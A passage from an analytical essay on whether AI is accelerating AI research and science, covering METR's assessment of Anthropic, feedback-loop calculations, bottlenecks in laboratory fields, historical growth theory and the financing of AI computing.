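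The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools came from early 2025, before AI could work alone for hours, and the programmers knew their projects so well that they needed little help. Their mistaken belief about their speed may be more relevant to the newer figures. They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they were working at 0.84 times their usual speed, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their fourfold gain would be 2.7-fold, but nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size.

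Such trials have also become harder to run. When METR tried again with newer tools, many programmers did not want to do their tasks without AI, and some held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. That makes the measured gain too small. In a METR survey from May 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. These are again self-reports, and most of the respondents do not work at the companies with the best models.

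Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure how quickly people finish tasks. Finishing tasks faster speeds up AI progress only if those tasks were holding it back. A company waiting for chips to finish an experiment gains little from writing the code sooner.

### The September 2026 calculation

Cunningham and colleagues' calculation connects these reports to the research loop. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three numbers:

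$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{return to research}} \times \underbrace{6.5}_{\text{effect of algorithms on AI}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{effect of AI on research}} > 1$$

The 6.5 comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past models trained with about 2.7 times as much compute have scored roughly 6.5 points higher, so a doubling adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount. With a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points more than double research effort. The threshold is therefore $1/6.5$, or about 15% more research effort per point.

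Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Switching to it would therefore have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

To see how much a point has been worth so far, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the fourfold gain in the Mythos Preview system card is right, and all of it came over those 16 points, each point added

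$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087,$$

or about 9%. Meeting the threshold over the same 16 points would have taken a gain of nearly twelvefold.

The 9% is probably too high as an average, because staff tend to exaggerate and because research also needs experiments, which don't run faster just because people work faster. But recent points may have a larger effect than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which was much use to them. An average over 16 points could therefore stay below 15% for some time after the latest points had exceeded 15%.

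They also outline a way to estimate the same number without asking staff. Older measurements suggest that one more point on the index is equivalent to having 15–30% more AI researchers. If a company spends its research budget well, the value of those extra AI researchers depends on the share of the budget spent on running them. Even if each point is equivalent to 30% more AI researchers, that share would have to be about half for each point to add 15% to research effort.

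No company publishes this share. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, so it could now be anywhere from a few per cent to most of the company's research computing. OpenAI evidently thinks AI coding is worth a lot of scarce chips, but the increase does not show how much research it gets in return. The increase also adds to research effort. If effort is growing faster than the threefold a year that Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and progress is not, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

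### Measuring the pace of progress

The most direct evidence of how far AI speeds up AI research is the rate at which a company's models improve, because a company can write nearly all its code with AI and still improve its models no faster than before. A METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to measure that rate. The team saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on staff and training compute, and Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

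The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence is mostly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out how much the estimate varies:

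| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when other developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

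The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the research loop.) Including the latest internal models makes that interpretation harder to believe and raises the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

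METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% figure is right, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one ($1 + 0.8 \times 0.9$). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. That removes the most obvious alternative but leaves others, such as better data or more staff. The public can follow only part of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI.

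Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR writes that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it, so publishing it in full might not settle the matter.

### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic already meets it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

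A company can pass that threshold while its research loop is still too weak to sustain an acceleration. Cotra's calculation helps to compare the two, because it estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each supplies half of normal progress and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve 3 times as fast to double the total. If algorithms supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, since AI may not be responsible for the whole speed-up.
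2. Better algorithms need both researchers and experiments. If the two are equally important and the computing power for experiments is unchanged, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much research labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that it has now reached about tenfold.

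Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from their latest internal models, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match. The match is less impressive because the first two steps leave a wide range and self-reports have been unreliable.

A tenfold gain in labour still falls short of the September threshold. Labour has half the weight in Cotra's model, so total research effort rises about 3.2-fold ($\sqrt{10}$). That averages 7% a point over 16 points of the index, or less if the newest models score more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A 7% gain per point would be about enough only if algorithms were improving as fast as Ho estimates.

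METR's main estimate also compares only two rates, one before October 2025 and one after. Anthropic kept adding chips and staff throughout. If the pace doubled once and then held steady while those inputs grew, the loop would still be below the threshold, because the pace would have kept rising if the loop were above it. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 with newer models may mean the pace is still rising, but that increase is small compared with the margin of error.

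The November assessment therefore makes the September conclusion less certain but does not overturn it. AI now appears to be speeding up progress substantially at a leading company, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. The two studies are not fully independent, because Cunningham works at METR.

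### Doubts about the measurements

Nearly all this evidence comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that companies now train their models specifically on such tasks, so rising scores need not mean the models are getting better at everything else research requires.

Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment in which AI agents worked on the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design and run their own studies without seeing the papers, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents could build the experimental software, but they did badly at choosing hypotheses, responding to feedback and abandoning failed approaches.

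Anthropic responds that choosing directions is a small part of the work. Breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Both sides can be right for a while, because if people had to do a tenth of the work and AI did the rest almost instantly, research could go up to ten times as fast before human judgement limited it. Anthropic expects human review of AI-written code to become a bottleneck if people cannot keep up with the amount.

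The other doubt is about motive. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public when it published *When AI builds itself*, which also urged an industry-wide pause in AI development. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the essay's figures were self-reported and unaudited. When METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic was about to sell shares and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which evidence of accelerating progress could help justify. Salvaggio also describes METR as close to the industry it monitors. METR says it took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Claude for the work.

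Anthropic's public statements have not always exaggerated the speed-up. Its Risk Report of August 2026 said that AI had made research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two but called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because Anthropic has a safety threshold at two, it has some reason to report a figure just below that, even if investors might prefer a higher one.

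Outsiders still cannot check most of this. On 4 December 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, told a committee of the British parliament that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not hand over the full report. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

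## Observations from other sciences: does faster discovery follow?

AI is unusually well suited to AI research, because nearly all of that research happens on computers. The research loop can transform the wider economy only if discovery also speeds up in fields that depend on laboratories, factories and patients.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If progress after 1925 had been that fast, people would have walked on the Moon in 1929. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects a similar speed-up in biology and medicine, with 50 to 100 years of research done in 5 to 10, according to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026).

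MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument has four steps:

1. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run it grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these increase AI research effort 25-fold a year.
2. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
3. Within two decades, AI will probably contribute as much research thinking as people do. From then on, total effort will grow at nearly the AI rate.
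4. A century of progress in a decade requires total effort to rise about 600-fold over those ten years. Even in their conservative case, with no software feedback loop and no further growth in training runs, AI effort grows fivefold a year, or roughly ten-million-fold in a decade.

The claim that AI effort is growing hundreds of times faster than human effort is based on comparing a yearly rise of 2,400% with one of 4%. Measured by doubling time, the gap is smaller, at about 80 times, because AI effort doubles every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years.

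Jones's research equation gives a similar answer for the fourth step. If human effort keeps growing by 4% a year and researchers never duplicate one another's work, the next century will use about 1,260 times as much research as the world now does in a year. To fit that into a decade, effort would have to almost double every year and end about 850 times as high as it started. The difficulty parameter doesn't affect this result, because reaching a given level of technology takes the same total research at either speed. If researchers do duplicate work, so that doubling their number makes progress only 41% faster, effort has to rise about 25,000-fold, which is still far less than ten-million-fold.

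The growth figures could therefore be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. It depends much more on the assumption that thinking can substitute for everything else in research. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in AI effort tenfold, from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. They do not derive this factor of ten from data, and no factor would be large enough if a field could not advance without more experiments.

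### Where a computer can check the answer

Mathematics needs almost no equipment, and AI produced a very large number of results in the field in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

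The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, leaving around 400 for people to read. OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after posting them because of a sign error.

Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in theoretical computer science. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

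This is a major discovery but not yet a technology, because an algorithm can beat exponential time on extremely large problems and still be slower than existing programs on the problems companies need to solve. The refutation also creates new work, since many other results in the field had assumed the hypothesis.

In cryptography, a discovery can have practical consequences within a day. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK had survived two years of expert review but had not been deployed. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's report, according to PostQuantum.com.

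A single working attack is enough to reject a cryptographic scheme, but a replacement has to survive repeated attempts to break it before it can be accepted. Those attempts are also computational work, so if AI can find attacks in days that experts miss for years, it could shorten the testing of new schemes as well as their design.

Theoretical physics has a similar example. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, the physicist and science writer von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to do a calculation that researchers knew how to do in principle but that seemed to require too much computation. Claude succeeded within about a month.

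Choosing a worthwhile question can remain difficult even when the answers are easy to check. The physicist Matthew Schwartz built a toolkit that lets Claude make exact calculations, and Claude found uses for them in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) reports that many of these connections were at first technically correct but scientifically unremarkable. Experts in each field had to steer the work towards questions they cared about.

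### Candidates and finished products

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to millions of researcher-years of laboratory work. But learning a protein's shape is an early step in developing a drug. Developers still have to find a compound that affects the protein strongly enough without serious side effects, then test it in cells, animals and people. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, therefore uses AlphaFold as an example of an enormous gain on one task that has not sped up progress on the wider problem very much.

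In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Scientific American, September 2026), Hall wrote that AI had not accelerated drug discovery or experimental biology nearly as much as it had mathematics. A computer can check a proof against formal rules, but a predicted protein function has to be tested in a living system.

Hypotheses now take much less time to produce. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes an AI system that reached in two days a hypothesis that had taken a laboratory most of a decade. The comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because a laboratory spends much of such a period testing its ideas in experiments. Google DeepMind calls validation the new bottleneck.

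Materials research has gone further in automating the tests. Meyer's *AI accelerating scientific discovery* cites A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that tried to make 58 target materials in 17 days, or between three and four a day. Its furnaces take as long as any others, whereas Kosmos, an AI research system, can do 200 runs in half a day because its experiments are computations. Trying to make a material is also far from showing that a battery or solar cell company could use it.

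Simulations could replace some experiments, but they need training data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields that already have good data, such as structural biology and materials science. The first successes may therefore be a poor guide to the fields that come next. Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, also warns that some announced advances were overstated and some simulated breakthroughs did not hold up in reality. As a senior Google executive, he has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

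### What happens to the time saved

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in Britain and the United States, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. If a researcher did 40 hours of work in 33 hours and spent the other seven on more of the same work, output would rise by about 21%.

The true gain may be smaller. Codreanu told Hall that among scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking the AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. The study also recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

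About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. A growing backlog means ideas are arriving faster than researchers can test them. The extra ideas may still be useful, since a laboratory that can test ten hypotheses a year may do better by picking them from a list of a thousand than from a list of twenty. That benefit depends on how well scientists, or AI, can tell which ideas are promising.

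Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a randomised trial that did not rely on people's estimates of time saved. Researchers gave 400 social scientists two months of access to Claude Code and followed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

The trial is weak evidence that papers will never follow, because six months is a short time to finish a study and write it up. The offer also changed behaviour only modestly. For example, 42% of the group with access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect on people who changed how they worked could therefore be much larger than the average effect. Scientists who had adopted coding agents on their own initiative produced more research, but they may have been more productive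 anyway.

Researchers also seem to use AI most where it is easiest to use. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Economists classified 207,000 research sessions with Claude for Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026). According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), most sessions involved data analysis or writing, but the researchers the economists surveyed considered generating ideas and collecting data most important.

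In a model by the same economists, current AI abilities would roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step would raise it 15- to 16-fold. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. These scenarios depend on the model's assumptions, and no one has observed a 16-fold gain.

### Why the slowest stage sets the pace

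Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who devised the research equation) co-led that Anthropic study. He had already worked out how bottlenecks limit research by applying the weak-link formula to the tasks within a research project. His main examples use an elasticity of substitution of one half and assume that people account for two thirds of research spending, with equipment, buildings and materials making up the rest.

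With that elasticity, and a fixed budget, the largest possible speed-up has a simple form:

$$\text{maximum speed-up} = \frac{1}{(\text{share of current spending on tasks that do not improve})^2}.$$

If all the equipment became infinitely productive while people kept doing their present tasks, the share of research left unimproved would be two thirds, and research would go 2.25 times as fast. But AI cannot replace a particle accelerator. If only half of the equipment's work became infinitely productive, the unimproved share would be five sixths, and research would go 1.44 times as fast.

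AI has to take over people's tasks to do much better than that. The table assumes that it is infinitely good at every task it takes over:

| Share of human research tasks AI takes over | Maximum speed-up if all equipment improves too | Maximum speed-up if half of it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.44 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
| 75% | 36 times | 9 times |
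| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |
| All | No limit | 36 times |

For a tenfold speed-up, or a century of progress in a decade, AI would have to take over at least 53% of human research tasks in the middle column and 78% in the right-hand column. That is easy to imagine in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is thinking. In drug development or particle physics, it would require robots or people to do much more physical work, however clever the AI became. The speed-ups are also only initial, and would shrink as the easier discoveries ran out.

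The numbers depend heavily on the elasticity. Jones takes it from his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated it separately for hundreds of fields by comparing teams with different members. Those estimates measure how well one scientist can make up for another, which may be a poor guide to how well thinking can make up for experiments. Jones also points out that a computer can now do in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

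Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, uses a formula with much weaker bottlenecks. He calculates research productivity by multiplying four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. Doubling the first three would make research eight times as productive even if testing stayed the same. He also says that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole pipeline, which fits Jones's formula better than his own. The growing backlogs suggest that testing holds laboratories back more than multiplication allows, though we can't infer the right elasticity from them.

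MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could add up to a century's worth of progress even if particle physics made none. Jones, by contrast, argues that slow fields limit the economy's total output just as slow tasks limit a project, so bottlenecks reduce the gain twice, within projects and across fields.

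Both can be right, because they measure different things. A decade of extraordinary theorems and algorithms might reasonably be called a century of intellectual progress, but it would do much less for economic growth if designs for power stations, medicines and machines still had to wait for tests.

### Delays AI could shorten

Long tests delay each discovery, but they don't necessarily limit how many discoveries are made each year. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight to test, and one candidate in ten succeeds. If AI designed candidates instantly, each would still take eight years to test. If AI also chose them so well that one in two succeeded, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs.

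The most promising way around slow experiments is to learn more from each one and run more at once, even if none of them goes faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest devoting AI work equivalent to millions of years of human research to designing the best experiments and analysing their results. AI could also reuse old data, and investors would have good reason to pay for many more simultaneous experiments.

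None of this helps when each experiment depends on the result of the last. If each trial takes eight years, only one can be completed in a decade, however many laboratories there are. Researchers could shorten the sequence if an early measurement, such as a blood test, reliably predicted the final result. They would first need enough completed trials to know that it did, and for some outcomes they may still have to wait for the final result.

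Automated laboratories spare technicians from mixing each sample and can run at night. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that current systems mostly automate some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder. Existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Cheaper robots would ease both problems, which is one way the machine replication loop could speed up the research loop.

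Other delays come from institutions. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists approvals for research on people, animals and pathogens, legal agreements to share data and materials, hiring, visas and peer review. Many of these take months, and training a scientist to work independently takes years. AI systems doing research would not need visas or doctorates, and they could draft applications and check papers. But AI cannot approve its own trials. Universities and governments would have to decide how much of the review to hand over to AI, and they might reasonably become more cautious if it sent them ten times as many proposals.

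The feedback loops can avoid some of the slowest stages, since better robots, solar panels and chips do not need clinical trials. Their delays are therefore probably shorter than those in medicine. They are longer than those in mathematics, because engineers still have to build a new machine and run it long enough to find out whether it breaks.

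## The economic record: past accelerations and the AI boom so far

Automated research would restart a loop that ran through most of human history, in which more people had more ideas and better ideas about farming fed more people. Michael Kremer, the economist behind the O-ring model, turned this into a theory of long-run growth in 1993. A simple version starts from a fixed amount of land, so that output is

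$$Y = A L^{1-\alpha},$$

where $A$ is technology, $L$ is the number of people and $\alpha$ is land's elasticity. Output per person is then $A L^{-\alpha}$, which falls as the population grows. If people keep having children until income is back at subsistence, better technology eventually leads to a larger population and no lasting rise in income.

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that the elasticity of output with respect to land in pre-industrial England was 0.54. At that value, a 45% improvement in technology lets the same land feed twice as many people ($2^{0.54} \approx 1.45$). If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea and ideas don't get harder to find, doubling the population doubles the rate at which technology improves, so the next doubling takes half as long.

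The population took 1,100 years to grow from 200 to 400 million. From that starting point, the theory predicts that the next four doublings would take 550, 275, 138 and 69 years. They took about 660, 140, 60 and 40. That is a fairly good match for a theory with a single mechanism, although the last three doublings took less time than it predicts.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the end of this loop to about 1880, when birth rates in richer countries began to fall. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by roughly 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of acceleration. AI that could replace people in both production and research would restart the loop.

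A feedback loop through AI could run much faster than the pre-industrial one, which worked through population growth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that in pre-industrial England a doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. The additional children also took years to grow up, whereas a company can build a data centre in one to three years.

The same theory predicts that growth will slow if AI does not replace researchers, because their number cannot keep rising for long once populations stop growing. Davidson therefore considers both stagnation and growth above 30% a year plausible this century.

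### Problems with the early data

World output grew by about 0.03% a year in early farming societies. It took thousands of years for the growth rate to reach 0.3%, and then only a few hundred to reach 3%. A simple curve fitted to the whole record reaches infinite output in 2047. Davidson does not treat this as a forecast, but many other simple curves also reach growth of 30% a year within decades.

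The early part of the record is mostly guesswork. Estimates of ancient output are largely calculated by multiplying estimated population by an assumed income near subsistence, so a theory based on population should be expected to fit them. Even for England, which has unusually good records, economic historians disagree about the basic pattern. One series shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500, and another estimate, for farming alone, puts the increase at 162%.

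A second objection is that one acceleration could account for most of the pattern. If growth was close to zero for millennia and then rose once, around the time of the Industrial Revolution, a smooth curve drawn through the data would still seem to bend upwards throughout. Bouscasse and colleagues' results for England fit this account, with no productivity growth between 1250 and 1590, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. But Kremer's very slow growth from 1200 to 1500 is also within their margin of error, so the English data do not rule out his theory.

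Davidson's fallback argument depends less on the early figures. It is that growth has increased greatly at least once, and 120 years of steady growth is not enough to show that another such increase can't happen. This is a reasonable argument against dismissing explosive growth, but it doesn't show when such growth would happen or that AI would cause it.

### The escape from land

The Industrial Revolution suggests another way for growth to accelerate. Before it, people got most of their energy from wood, animal feed and food, all of which needed land. Coal needed very little land, so steam engines let the economy grow without a matching increase in fields and forests.

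Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of output with respect to land fell from 0.54 to 0.29 between 1760 and 1860. They infer this from rents, which rose only modestly while the population and the capital stock grew very quickly. If land had remained as important, it would have become much more expensive. Doubling the number of workers and machines on the same land would have raised output by 38% in 1760 and by 64% in 1860.

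The fall in land's elasticity explains much of the growth that economists might otherwise attribute to better technology. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity grew by 16% per decade between 1800 and 1870 if they hold land's elasticity constant, but by 5% if they let it fall.

Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for accelerating growth, $r + d > 1$, roughly shows how much difference this could make. Workers and capital were the inputs that could grow along with output, so $d$ counts both. It rose from 0.46 in 1760 to 0.71 in 1860. Adding the modern US return to research, 0.32, gives totals of 0.78 and 1.03. Once higher output no longer led to more people, only capital counted, and the total fell to 0.67. These sums are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the return to research in 1760, and any value above 0.54 would put the economy over the threshold from the start.

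AI might reduce the economy's dependence on labour, as coal reduced its dependence on land. Labour's share of income should then fall, and it has. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the share at 52.7% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But the share started falling well before companies had useful AI, and other changes, such as weaker competition between employers, can also lower it. A continued fall of several percentage points within a few years would be much stronger evidence. Even the shift away from land was gradual, with land's output elasticity taking a century to halve.

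### Speed records and slow adoption

South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13.2% a year at the peak of the country's boom, and China's electricity production grew by about 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007. Both figures come from a forum post, *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, which gives no source for them. At those rates, capital would double in 5.6 years and electricity production in 5.2, about twice as long as it would take at 30% growth. Both countries were catching up with richer ones, so they could buy proven equipment from abroad, whereas a world economy growing at that pace would have to make all its own.

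Output of individual products has grown much faster. US tank production, for example, doubled about every five and a half months during the Second World War. Tanks were a small part of the economy at first, so the government could take workers, steel and factories from other industries to make them. AI chips are in a similar position today. Their growth shows how quickly an economy can expand one industry, but it is weak evidence of how quickly all industries could expand together.

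Electricity is the standard example of a useful technology that took decades to raise output. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories made large gains only in the 1920s. According to the economic historian Paul David, factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often required a new building.

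Businesses need less new equipment to adopt AI than they did to adopt electricity. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow, and mostly took the form of subscriptions. Unlike firms in earlier technology waves, the typical firm was investing little in new equipment. Companies can therefore start using AI much sooner than factories could switch to electric motors. They may still need years to reorganise their work around it, and using AI by subscription makes it easy to delay those changes.

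### How fast the boom is growing

The investment loop depends on AI revenue paying for more chips. This is already partly happening. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing accounts for most of AI companies' expenses, so much of what customers pay goes towards chips. Revenue started from a small base, but the leading AI companies' combined total rose more than ninefold in 2023–2024, according to Epoch AI.

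Computing capacity is easier to track than revenue. In January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined power of more than 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The same month, Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated how fast the total had grown since 2022. Newer figures show a slower pace:

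| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Computing capacity, in the latest year | 2.6 times | 9 months |
| Capacity for running AI agents, in the latest year | 4.6 times | 5–6 months |
| Capital spending by five big technology companies | 1.7 times | 16 months |
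| The same companies' cash flow from operations | 1.23 times | 3.3 years |

The chip sales figure comes from You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, and the two figures for the latest year come from Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The spending and cash flow rates are Epoch AI's estimates for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026.

If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too. The seven-month doubling time therefore partly reflects the surge in 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold. There is some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI says the slowdown is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Either way, the growth rate of computing power is not rising, as it would if the investment loop were accelerating on its own.

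Capacity for running AI agents has grown faster because newer chips have better memory and faster connections to one another, which matter more for this work than raw calculating speed. Still, Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the units of text that AI models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply.

### Who pays for the chips

The five companies' spending has grown so fast that they can no longer cover it with the cash from their operations. Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that it did so by the second quarter. Analysts' forecasts of the companies' 2026 AI spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Amazon's operating cash flow rose by 30% in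 the year to March, but the company had $1.2 billion left after investment, down from about $26 billion a year earlier.

The companies are covering the difference by borrowing, selling shares and leasing equipment (FactSet, 2026). Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds (The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*). All five remain profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of a chip over its useful life, even though the company pays for it up front.

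If both trends continued, the ratio of capital spending to cash flow would grow about 38% a year (1.7/1.23 ≈ 1.38). One year after spending equaled cash flow, the companies would need outside money or savings for about 28% of their capital spending, and after two years for about 48%.

These percentages understate how much the boom depends on future AI revenue. Much of the companies' cash comes from advertising, online shopping and ordinary software, so a data centre that Alphabet pays for out of search advertising counts as self-financed even if its AI products have not yet earned anything. Company accounts do not show how much of the spending AI revenue covers.

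A rough calculation suggests that the AI boom could continue without outside investors, but considerably more slowly. Computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year while spending has grown 1.7-fold, so each dollar buys nearly 50% more computing power every year. If spending could grow only as fast as cash flow, computing power would grow about 1.8-fold a year and double every 14 months instead of every nine. The calculation is rough because it compares five companies' spending with worldwide chip sales, and some of that spending goes on buildings.

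### Electricity for the data centres

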